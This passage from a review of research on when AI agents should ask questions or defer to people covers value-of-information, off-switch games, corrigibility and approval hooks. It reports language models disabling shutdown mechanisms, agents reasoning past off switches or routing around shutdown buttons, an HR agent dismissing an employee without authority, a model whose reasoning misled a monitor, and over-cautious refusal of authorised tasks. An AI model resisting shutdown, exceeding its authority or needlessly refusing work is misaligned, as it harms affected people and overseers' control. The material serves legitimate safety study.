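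Later work extended the method to a choice between several experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) also identifies a theoretical weakness in the earlier training penalties, including Mozannar and Sontag's. Training with those penalties may not produce a perfect combination of model and hand-off rule, even when one is achievable.

Learning to defer requires records of a person's past decisions, which an agent with a new user does not have. Even without these records, it is sometimes obvious whether the person or the agent is better placed to decide. For example, a traveller knows best whether they would give up a window seat for an earlier flight, but an agent may know better than its user whether deleting one database table will break another.

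### What an answer is worth

The basic rule assumes that one answer removes all doubt, but an answer often removes only part of it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, therefore calculate how much each possible question would improve the agent's decision:

$$\text{net value of a question} = \sum_{y} P(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b) - c$$

$b$ is the agent's current beliefs about what the user wants, and $V(b)$ is the average result of the best action given those beliefs. $P(y)$ is the chance of hearing answer $y$, and $b_y$ is what the agent would then believe. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive net value. Asking a user to choose between two equally welcome sodas therefore has no value.

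To apply the formula, a language model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, generates the possible answers to a question, and calculates how each answer would change those probabilities. Dong and colleagues tested this in two versions of a guessing game. Identifying an animal earned one point in the first, and diagnosing a disease earned ten in the second. They compared the method with asking a fixed number of questions, asking until the model reached a set confidence, and not asking. The table shows the scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash after subtracting the penalty for asking questions.

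| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Its score | Value-of-information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The best alternative to the value-of-information method changed with the cost of asking, so a developer can't rely on a confidence threshold tuned for one setting in another. The value-of-information method adjusted without tuning and did better than the alternatives at the three lower costs, but worse at the two highest. At a cost of 0.20, the agent would have scored higher by asking no questions. The formula is sound, but it relies on the model's probabilities, which were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

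### When to ask during a long task

In a long task, the value of an answer also changes as the work proceeds. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* by giving agents the missing information at set points, whether or not the agents had noticed it was missing. They used 84 underspecified tasks from *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark made by removing details from complete instructions. The missing detail could be the goal (what to produce), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule to follow) or background context.

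A simulated user supplied the detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual length of a run with complete instructions. The agents could not ask questions. In other runs, they had the full instructions from the start or never received the detail. The experiment included more than 6,000 runs across four models. The table gives the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded, for short tool-use tasks (MCP-Atlas) and code repairs (SWE-Bench Pro).

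| Missing detail | From the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, tool use | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, code repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, code repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through. In one task, the user wanted a spreadsheet-friendly file. Agents told early that this meant CSV produced it directly, while those told at 90% had already finished the job in another format. Information about missing inputs lost its value more gradually, perhaps because agents could partly make up for not having it by exploring.

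Gulati and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. If a fraction $C(t)$ of the actions taken by time $t$ depended on the missing detail, an answer at time $t$ has at most $1-C(t)$ of its original value. The model assumes the agent cannot undo those actions. This fits the short tool-use tasks better than coding tasks, because an agent can rewrite code.

The study's abstract overstates the danger of late answers by claiming that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than none. In code repair, answers given 70% and 90% of the way through beat no answer for all four kinds of missing detail. Each figure in the table comes from only about 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences are weak evidence. A third set of tasks, simulated office work, was so hard that agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions, and the timing of clarifications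 about the goal made no reliable difference.

Late answers also waste work. In the office tasks, the share of actions taken before the answer that did not appear in runs with full instructions rose from zero when the answer came at the 10% point to 22% when it came at the 90% point. Some of those actions were probably useful exploration, so the share is an upper limit on the waste.

Gulati and colleagues let three models, all since replaced by newer ones, decide for themselves whether and when to ask questions in the office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically at the midpoint, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In the tool-use tasks, answers about a missing goal helped most 10% of the way through, well before the point at which either GPT-5.2 or Claude typically asked.

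An agent should sometimes wait before asking, though, because it may find the answer on its own. Suppose its next step has a chance $q$ of settling the doubt, but the risk that the step rests on a wrong assumption adds an average of $w$ minutes of work. Asking now adds $c$ minutes, while taking the step first adds an average of $(1-q)c + w$ minutes, so the agent should wait when $qc > w$. If a question takes five minutes and the step has a 40% chance of settling the doubt, waiting saves an average of two minutes of asking and is better when $w$ is less than two. The flight agent should therefore search for seats before asking, since a search leaves nothing to undo, but should ask any question before cancelling.

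### Where the numbers come from

All these calculations depend on knowing the costs, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that they are usually unknown in practice. If an agent estimates that a bad deletion would cost 50 minutes when it would actually cost 5,000, it will act when it is 90% confident, although it should be 99.9% confident. The true cost may depend on things the agent can't see, such as whether a backup exists.

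A question and a mistake may also affect different people. A question takes the user's time, but the human-resources agent that dismissed an employee without authority did most of its harm to the employee. If *L* covers only the user's losses, the agent will ask too rarely about actions that mainly affect others. The formula can include other people's losses, but someone has to decide how much they count.

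Waiting for an answer adds a further cost, $d$, which changes the threshold to $1-(c+d)/L$. If an hour's delay is counted as a cost of 60 minutes, the deletion threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.87. In some situations, halting does more harm than a mistaken action would. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes this problem in Electric Elves, a system of software assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered meals for a research group. If an assistant asked whether its user would be on time and waited for a reply, it could hold up everyone else at the meeting, but if it decided alone, it might cancel a meeting that its user was about to join.

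Scerri and colleagues replaced this single choice with a planned sequence of actions. An assistant could ask, postpone the meeting briefly to allow more time for a reply, and decide for itself if none came. The system made thousands of such decisions over several months of daily use. LookOut also let its questions expire, and waited longer for a reply when the user seemed more likely to want help.

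Users differ in how much interruption they will accept, and the agent rarely knows a user's limit beforehand. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) studied the trade-off between interrupting users and making mistakes, using eight models and simulated customers who revealed their preferences only when asked. They counted each question as one unit of the user's attention and added up to two more if another model judged it hard to read or not worth asking. Two human annotators then compared conversations with equal numbers of questions. In 75% of the cases where they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher total more tiring.

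Limiting agents to one, two or three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 73%, 52% and 36% respectively, and lowered task scores by 7.1, 4.0 and 2.8 points on a 100-point scale. A three-question limit was better for users willing to give up more than about two points to save one unit of attention, while more patient users were better off without it. The limit also needs to suit the model. On telephone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and scored 5.5 points higher than when it didn't ask, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9 points.

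A developer can tell the agent how busy its user is. In *LHAW*, each question Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked raised task success more when the user was described as a busy executive than when the user was described as readily available. But Zhang and colleagues found that instructions gave only loose control over how often agents asked. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention cost by 16%. A version of the value-of-information method, which compared each question's estimated benefit with a set cost, did not reduce it. Only a hard limit worked reliably.

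### Fixed rules for irreversible actions

A developer can also do the opposite and require approval for certain actions, however confident the agent is. Such rules matter most for irreversible actions, where weighing a mistake against a question is least reliable. If a mistake would waste five million minutes and a question takes five, the agent needs to be 99.9999% sure before it acts alone. Checking that a model's confidence is accurate to that degree would take millions of comparable cases. In practice, nobody can tell an agent that meets the threshold from one that falls far short, so requiring the agent to ask every time is a reasonable substitute.

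Rare disasters also add up in a way that averages conceal. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm and judge an agent by its chance of avoiding one over its whole run. If $\mu_t$ is the chance of getting through step $t$ safely, given that nothing has gone wrong before, the overall chance is the product

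$$\mu_1 \times \mu_2 \times \cdots \times \mu_T$$

An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps safely. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor to show it what to do in the current situation. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided one.

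A fixed rule is also harder for a model to reason its way around. In Anthropic's incident A, Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation, and any calculation based on that belief would have favoured uploading the package. In incident B, an explicit ban worked where further evidence did not.

One argument against fixed rules is that a category such as "irreversible actions" is too broad. Sending an email is irreversible, but most emails are harmless, and a user who has to approve each one will soon stop reading them. Approval then offers little protection against a dangerous email. A fixed list of actions can also miss harm that builds up through steps that each look minor, and requiring the system to ask first can cause damage when the situation is urgent and the person is away.

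Some irreversible actions can eventually stop needing approval. Plaut and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, an agent can ask a mentor for help at a rate that falls towards zero, while its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's. The mentor's behaviour must follow a pattern that the agent could learn from examples, and what is safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. An agent that has often had approval to delete temporary files from one folder might then stop asking about them. But similarity can be hard to judge, since two files named final_report.pdf can look almost identical to an agent when only one is safe to delete.

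These arguments support always requiring approval for a short list of severe actions and weighing everything else case by case. Scerri and colleagues built a system of this kind after users asked for more control. Their assistants still weighed costs and benefits, but users could forbid particular actions or insist on making certain decisions themselves, and the assistants' calculations could not override those constraints. Limits on how many questions an agent can ask also need to exempt required approvals. Zhang and colleagues did not count compulsory confirmations towards an agent's limit, so an agent that had used up its optional questions could still stop for a required approval.

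## Uncertainty about human wishes as a reason to defer

An agent can use a cost threshold to decide when to ask a question, but this assumes that it will accept the answer, even if the answer is to stop. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to refuse to stop, because it cannot achieve the goal once someone has switched it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed that the agent should instead aim at whatever the person wants, while remaining unsure what that is. The paper showed that this uncertainty can give the agent a reason of its own to leave the off switch working.

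### The off-switch game

The agent is considering a single action. It can act without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off. Let $U$ be the action's value to the person, which the person knows and the agent does not. Switching off is worth 0.

Acting at once is worth $E[U]$, the average of $U$ over everything the agent thinks possible. A perfectly rational person allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative, so waiting is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as $U$ and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages, so

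$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\,0)$$

Waiting is therefore at least as good as either of the other two moves, and it is better than both whenever the agent thinks the action might help but might also harm.

Suppose an agent is considering clearing out an old folder. It believes there is a 60% chance that this is worth 10 to the user and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off has a value of 0. Waiting for the user to decide has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the user stops the agent in the bad case.

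The agent gains from waiting only because the user's choice depends on $U$. If the user approved half of all proposals at random, waiting would be worth −1, and the agent would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random shutdown to a lightning strike, which carries no information about whether the action was a good idea.

### People who make mistakes

If the user makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, which is still more than the alternatives. Waiting stops being the best option once the agent is confident enough.

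| Chance that clearing the folder is worth 10 | Act | Switch off | Defer to a perfect user | Defer to a user who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −11 | 0 | 3 | −0.4 |
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 7.88 |

With the fallible user, the agent should defer only when its confidence is between about 33% and 89%. It should switch itself off below that range and act without deferring above it.

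Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a more forgiving kind of human error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. If the agent's belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of deferring over the next best move is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 r - |\mu|\,k$$

where $r$ measures how strongly the person's chance of approving rises with $U$, and $k$ is the chance that the person overrules the agent's best guess. Deferring pays when the agent is unsure and the person's choices track what matters. It does not pay for a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, since the car has little doubt about what to do and the toddler would press the switch for no good reason. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of belief and any pattern of human error.

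A developer could make the agent defer more by exaggerating its uncertainty. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this strengthened the agent's incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

The opposite fault, ignoring uncertainty, may be more common. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that standard neural networks give a single best prediction with no measure of doubt. They prove that when a person's rationality is limited, an agent will stay under that person's supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person wants.

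They also identify a problem in how developers collect data on human preferences. Developers often show someone two answers from a language model and require them to pick the better one. A person who finds the answers impossible to compare may choose one today and the other tomorrow. A system that learns from those choices infers that the person is unreliable, which weakens its reason to defer to them.

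### When the agent has learned enough, or thinks it has

The last row of the table leads to the best-known objection to the off-switch result, the problem of "fully updated deference". An agent that keeps learning about the user will eventually be sure enough to stop deferring. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) traces the objection to MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research organisation, which raised it against the approach of Russell's group at Berkeley.

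An agent can have a reason not to defer even before it has learned anything. Suppose the agent that is 60% sure could disable its off switch, read the user's messages until it knew $U$, and then clear the folder only if the user would benefit. This plan is worth 6, while deferring to the fallible user is worth 3.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not cover this case, because it assumes that the agent can learn about $U$ only from the person's use of the switch.

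One reply is that an agent that has learned what the user wants would be right to stop deferring. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's preferences from those orders and acts on them. If the second robot's model of the person is correct, it does at least as well on average, and the two are equal only if the person never gives a bad order. In the folder example, obeying the fallible user at 99% confidence results in an average loss of 1.82. The paper's own example is a self-driving car, which should hand control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in snow but not to a child who has switched on manual mode by accident.

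This reply depends on the agent being right. A confidently wrong agent, the kind people want an off switch for, would reach the same conclusion by the same calculation.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error can stop an agent from deferring. In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person knows which. In 10% of games, a programmer has reversed a sign, so the agent counts the −50 as +54. The faulty agent is still uncertain, but only about whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than the safe action is worth, so it takes the risky one whatever the person says. The disaster happens in 5% of games, for an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the person can gain from the other 95%. Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty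 agent has no reason to obey it.

The agent therefore needs to be uncertain about the right things. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI that wants to satisfy human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is unsure only about the colour, so asking people would not make it reconsider the paperclips.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that an agent might not value learning at all, and that even one that does may not be certain it will learn people's actual preferences. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the usual proof that free information cannot hurt can fail when an agent's actions change how likely the possible situations are, as they often do when other people respond to them.

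To partly make up for bad models, Milli and colleagues recommend erring towards a model that considers too much. In their simulations, a robot whose model left out something the person cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than a robot that followed every order. A robot whose model included irrelevant considerations was more obedient and still did well in the end.

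They also gave the robot a trial period in which it obeyed ten orders and checked whether its model could explain each one. Frequent mismatches suggested that the model was missing something, so the robot kept obeying. This improved results when the model was incomplete and did no harm when it was complete. Carey objects that such a check protects only against the kinds of error it can detect.

### When each side knows something the other does not

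In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows. An agent that has just read 300 files usually knows things its user does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an agent has a script for deleting some files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The script suits one version or the other, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs if the script runs:

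| | Script for 1.0 | Script for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks for permission but cannot say which script it has. A user with version 1.0 refuses, because approving would give an average payoff of −1, while a user with version 2.0 approves, because the average is +2. Over all four cases, this policy's average payoff is 1.

The agent does better if it runs the 1.0 script without asking and asks only about the 2.0 script, which could crash the computer. That policy is worth 1.75, because users with version 1.0 no longer turn down a script that would have worked. A perfectly rational user and an agent whose only goal is to help them can therefore do best when the agent sometimes acts without asking.

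If the agent can say which script it has, the user can approve only matching scripts and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an agent able to pass on everything it has observed loses nothing by always deferring. This is a good reason for approval prompts to include what the agent has found out as well as what it wants to do.

Partial improvements are less dependable and can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent always asked when the user could see only the first digit of the version number, but its best policy when the user could see the full number was to run one of the two scripts without asking. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which giving the agent one more possible message changes its best policy from always asking to hardly ever asking. They do not know how often such cases arise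 in practice. In each case, the user gets a higher payoff when the agent defers less, so the loss of deference is a concern mainly when that payoff leaves out something the user cares about.

### Asking because a situation is unfamiliar

An agent can also defer when its situation is unlike any it has met before, and it does not need to estimate $U$ to do so. The agent that Plaut, Zhu and Russell studied asks a mentor what to do in such situations. Their guarantee covered only avoiding catastrophe, which an agent might do while accomplishing very little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) adds a guarantee of high reward in settings where some mistakes are permanent.

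The mentor does not have to be perfectly rational either. The same paper describes a 2019 result by Kosoy, in which the agent's performance approaches the best possible if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of choosing the best one. For many tasks, it is easier to find someone who avoids disasters than someone who always gives the right answer.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor to ask and can only act or abstain. It abstains when a situation looks too unfamiliar. The agent can gradually learn where acting is worthwhile if some situations are familiar enough to try. If every situation is far from anything it knows, it cannot learn safely. The paper's guarantee also weakens exponentially with the number of features needed to describe a situation, so it offers little assurance for an agent that works with web pages and email.

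### Deference as a goal in its own right

Carey proposes instead programming the agent to shut down on command, whatever it believes about the person's wishes. In the game with the sign error, the person can then order the safe action and shut the agent down if it does something else. The payoff is 1 when the agent works properly and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. This approach requires one small piece of code to be correct, rather than the agent's whole model of what people want.

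The agent may still have a reason to avoid situations in which someone can give the command. When Carey added a route around the shutdown button, the faulty agent took it. A large reward for shutting down made even the working agent shut down. Giving the agent a reward equal to what it would lose by shutting down worked only if avoiding the button carried a small penalty. When avoiding the button brought a small benefit, the agent avoided it.

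Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down without trying to interfere. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) tries to achieve this by giving the agent five separate goals: waiting for the person's decision, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Nayebi weights these goals so that success at the task can never make up for failing to wait.

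In a simplified version with only waiting and the task, suppose the task payoff always lies between −20 and 20. Acting alone can then gain at most 40 over waiting. If waiting adds $w$ to the score and acting alone subtracts $w$, any $w$ above 20 makes the agent wait. This holds however confident the agent is, however often the person errs, and whatever either side knows, so this scoring rule avoids the problems with fully updated deference and private information.

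The drawback is that Nayebi's agent waits for approval whenever it can, even when it is right and the person is likely to be wrong. Nayebi also shows that corrigibility does not guarantee good results, since a careless person can approve an agent's harmful actions.

Nayebi extends the proof to tasks with many steps and to goals that the agent has learned imperfectly. However, no choice of weights satisfies the extended proof's conditions unless the agent values each step less than one ninth as much as the step before. An agent that plans ahead over a long task would not discount later steps so steeply.

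Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar design by giving a shutdown instruction a priority that no amount of task success can outweigh. They caution that this priority is hard to learn from examples of people's preferences, because whether a person wants a shutdown depends on what they have just said. Written instructions may not be enough either, and they cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several 2025 language models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message.

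Training might still produce a lasting disposition to defer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that rewarding an agent for deferring and penalising it for avoiding shutdown could make corrigibility a "stable attractor". Roughly, an agent that mostly defers would let its developers find and fix the cases where it does not, so small faults would tend to shrink. The argument is plausible for faults developers can see, but weaker for an agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

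Deriving deference from uncertainty explains when a person's answer is worth having. It applies to situations that no developer foresaw, and it distinguishes a worried owner from a toddler without a separate rule for each. The agent also has no motive to get around the person, because the person's decision helps it achieve its own goal. Directly specified deference, however, can still work when the agent's beliefs are wrong, which matters most for the severe actions that already justify a fixed approval rule.

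A developer who specifies deference must also decide when it applies. The usual definition of the shutdown problem, from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, requires that an agent neither prevent nor cause its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent whose actions are about to lead to a catastrophe should be able to encourage people to stop it. It also limits the ban on preventing shutdown to specified circumstances. A driverless car could then obey a shutdown request from its owner but ignore one from a toddler in the back seat, if someone had anticipated that case.

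## The parts of a well-built pause

An agent that decides to defer still has to hold back the action, ask for what it needs and then do only what the person agreed to. Suppose, as in the earlier example, a manager at a company with two employees called Sarah asks a human-resources agent to "give Sarah a bonus". The agent could still guess the missing details and call the payroll tool, so a good pause starts with a mechanism that can block the call.

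### The check before the tool call

Many agent products have a hook, a piece of code that runs whenever the agent tries to use a tool and can block the call. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists hooks in Claude Code, Cursor and several other products, all of which make the tool wait for the hook's decision. Some agents write a short program that calls several tools at once. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes software that scans such a program before it runs and holds it back if any of the calls needs approval.

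Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian set out what such a hook should look for in their Informed Abstention Framework. It recognises three gaps, each with its own recovery:

| Gap | What is wrong | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The tool call lacks a required field | Ask for that field |
| Verification | The agent cannot confirm something it relies on | Make one limited check, then hand off if that fails |
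| Authority | Nobody has explicitly approved a high-impact step | State the consequences and request approval, or hand off |

In the bonus case, the hook blocks the call and returns the names of the missing fields so the agent can ask for them. The manager replies that Sarah Smith should get $500 for covering night shifts.

Every field now has a value, but company policy requires explicit approval for bonuses. A second model, called a guard, reads the conversation and decides whether the manager has approved this payment. Searching for words like "yes" or "confirm" would take less computation, but could miss an approval such as "go ahead and delete the staging database as we discussed". The guard does not see the agent's reasoning, which is sensible because Mythos 5's reasoning in incident A led a monitor to conclude that no harm was being done.

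Once the manager approves, the agent submits the payment, and the software checks the payroll ledger for a new entry up to five times at half-second intervals. If none appears, the software warns that it could not confirm the payment. This check comes too late to prevent a wrong payment, but it can stop the agent from reporting that a payment succeeded when it didn't.

### What the person sees while the agent waits

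*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the software saves the exact call, sends the approval request and tells the agent how long the wait may be. While the payment awaits approval, the agent can work on something else. For example, it could draft a note congratulating Sarah, but should not send it yet. If the manager refuses, the agent receives the reason along with the refusal.

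The approval prompt should describe the saved call accurately, which is harder to guarantee if the agent writes the prompt. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) recommends that separate, trusted software generate the prompt from the call. The manager would see Sarah Smith's employee number, the amount and the reason exactly as the payroll tool will receive them. The agent's own explanation would appear in a separate box, marked as possibly false.

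Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 15 language models acting as approvers. The models caught 30% of the harmful calls when they were given the agent's description and 98% when they were given the software-generated prompt. With the software-generated prompt, they also refused 16% of harmless calls that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of placeholder text in the test materials. The test included no people, and an accurate prompt won't help people who don't read it.

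The replies a person can give also matter. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey covering runtime approval in 15 systems, found that most ask for approval of single commands or tool calls. A few, including the coding agent Devin, let the person add comments or changes to an approval at certain stages. With that option, a manager who thinks $500 is too much could change it to $400 instead of refusing and starting again.

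### Tying the reply to one action

A bare "yes" does not specify what the manager agreed to. *Loop Engineering* (2026), which is about coding agents, treats an approval as a receipt that the software can use once. Just before acting, the software checks every part of the receipt, and a single failure voids the approval. Applied to the bonus, the receipt might look like this:

| Part of the receipt | Bonus example | The approval fails if |
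|---|---|---|
| Approver | The manager | The manager is not allowed to approve bonuses |
| Action and scope | One bonus payment | The agent tries to change Sarah's salary |
| Target | Sarah Smith, live payroll system | The payment would go to Sarah Jones |
| Version | $500, for night shifts | The amount or reason has changed |
| Time issued | 10:15, valid for one hour | The hour has passed |
| Used | No | The agent has already made the payment |

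Kodathala and colleagues compare this with European rules for online payments, which require the code a customer enters to be tied to the amount and the payee. Changing either makes the code invalid.

Many developer tools do not yet offer this protection. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software frameworks for building and running agents, and could measure how reliably eight of them tied an approval to the approved call. Three did so reliably, one did so partly, and in the other four the details could change between approval and execution. Five frameworks also let an approval work twice if the software returned to an earlier saved state. A system that crashed after paying Sarah and then restarted from a saved copy might pay her again. Developers can close several of these gaps themselves, for instance by storing approvals separately from the agent's saved state.

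*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) prevents the double payment by marking the approval as used before the action begins. If the system crashes at that moment, the approval stays used even though the payment may not have gone through. Someone then has to check the ledger and perhaps ask the manager again, but that is usually better than paying twice.

### If circumstances change during the wait

The manager might not reply until the afternoon, by which time Sarah Smith may have resigned or another manager may have paid her the same bonus. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tests for it with 66 tasks in which an agent reads something, such as a calendar, and acts on it in a later step. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), combining rewritten prompts, monitoring and merged tool calls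 reduced the share of runs with this flaw from 12% to 8%.

An expiry time limits how stale an approval can become, but a lot can change before it expires. The software should also recheck the relevant facts immediately before acting. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) recommends this for agents that use web browsers, since there is no standard way to freeze a page while an agent decides what to do. The page can still change after the recheck, but there is much less time for that to happen.

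Someone has to choose which changes void an approval. If any new entry in the payroll ledger did, the manager of a busy company would have to approve the same bonus again and again. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, the application lists the permitted changes and the facts that must stay the same, and the user or a policy confirms the list. For the bonus, those facts might be that Sarah Smith still works there and has not already received this payment.

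An approved action can also depend on something outside the prompt. If the manager approves "the standard bonus" and someone then edits the policy that sets it, the approved words stay the same while the payment changes. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) found a similar problem in 296 of 542 sets of code changes, where the file a person would have approved stayed the same but files it referred to changed. Showing the actual amount avoids the problem for a bonus, but a program may depend on too many files to show.

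Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want the software to record the time, the blocked tool, the unmet condition, the user's message, the recovery and its result, whatever the outcome. Without this record, a justified pause can look the same as a crash. The record also helps if the manager later disputes the payment, but none of the ten frameworks that Kodathala and colleagues audited appeared to produce an approval record that an outsider could verify.

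### The trial of the Informed Abstention Framework

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested their three checks on 144 simulated scenarios involving human resources or running computer servers. The agent was supposed to pause in the 120 hazardous scenarios and go ahead in the other 24, where the user had supplied whatever was missing.

They ran seven models under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no pause policy and was told to work efficiently and not delay. In the second, it was told to avoid guessing and to make sure that users wanted sensitive actions. The third added the software checks. Each cell below gives the percentage of hazardous scenarios in which the agent or the software stopped the action, then the percentage of authorised tasks that the agent completed.

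| Model | No policy | Written instruction | Software checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 / 79 | 83 / 4 | 90 / 92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68 / 71 | 78 / 79 | 90 / 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 / 92 | 63 / 83 | 88 / 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69 / 25 | 76 / 4 | 91 / 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 / 29 | 76 / 8 | 90 / 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 / 46 | 82 / 63 | 91 / 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74 / 54 | 78 / 67 | 88 / 83 |

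Without a policy, the models erred in opposite directions. Llama completed nearly all the authorised tasks but stopped only half the hazardous ones. The two Claude models failed to complete most authorised tasks. They did this slightly more often than they stopped hazardous tasks, so their caution did not track the actual risk. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call both patterns compliance bias, but the Claude models' error is over-deferral.

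The software checks narrowed the ranges to 87.5–91% of hazardous actions stopped and 75–92% of authorised tasks completed. The written instruction had less predictable effects. It made GPT-4o and the Claude models ask again for confirmation the user had already given, while GPT-5.4-mini and the Gemini models improved on both measures.

The software checks may not account for all of the recovery in completed tasks. The third condition also told agents not to ask again once the user had approved an action. That instruction addresses the fault that had reduced GPT-4o's completion rate to 4%, and the trial did not test it without the checks. It is less likely to explain the extra hazardous actions stopped, since it encourages agents to act. The completion rates also come from only 24 scenarios, so one scenario changes a rate by about four percentage points.

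Some of the labels are debatable. In one hazardous scenario, the user asks for a $5,000 bonus for Sarah Smith's fourth-quarter performance. The response labelled correct is to stop for explicit approval, but many managers would think they had just given it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian acknowledge that their framework favours explicit, documented approval, whereas some organisations rely on verbal or retrospective approval.

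They also describe the results as preliminary and limited to two fields of work. Authority gaps make up 45% of the hazardous scenarios because the source benchmarks contained many of them, and missing details are probably more common in practice. They attribute the remaining 9–12.5% of hazardous scenarios to agents that declined on their own without calling a tool, so the hook had nothing to check or record. If so, the figures understate safety, because those agents avoided the hazardous action.

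### Software checks and the model's own judgement

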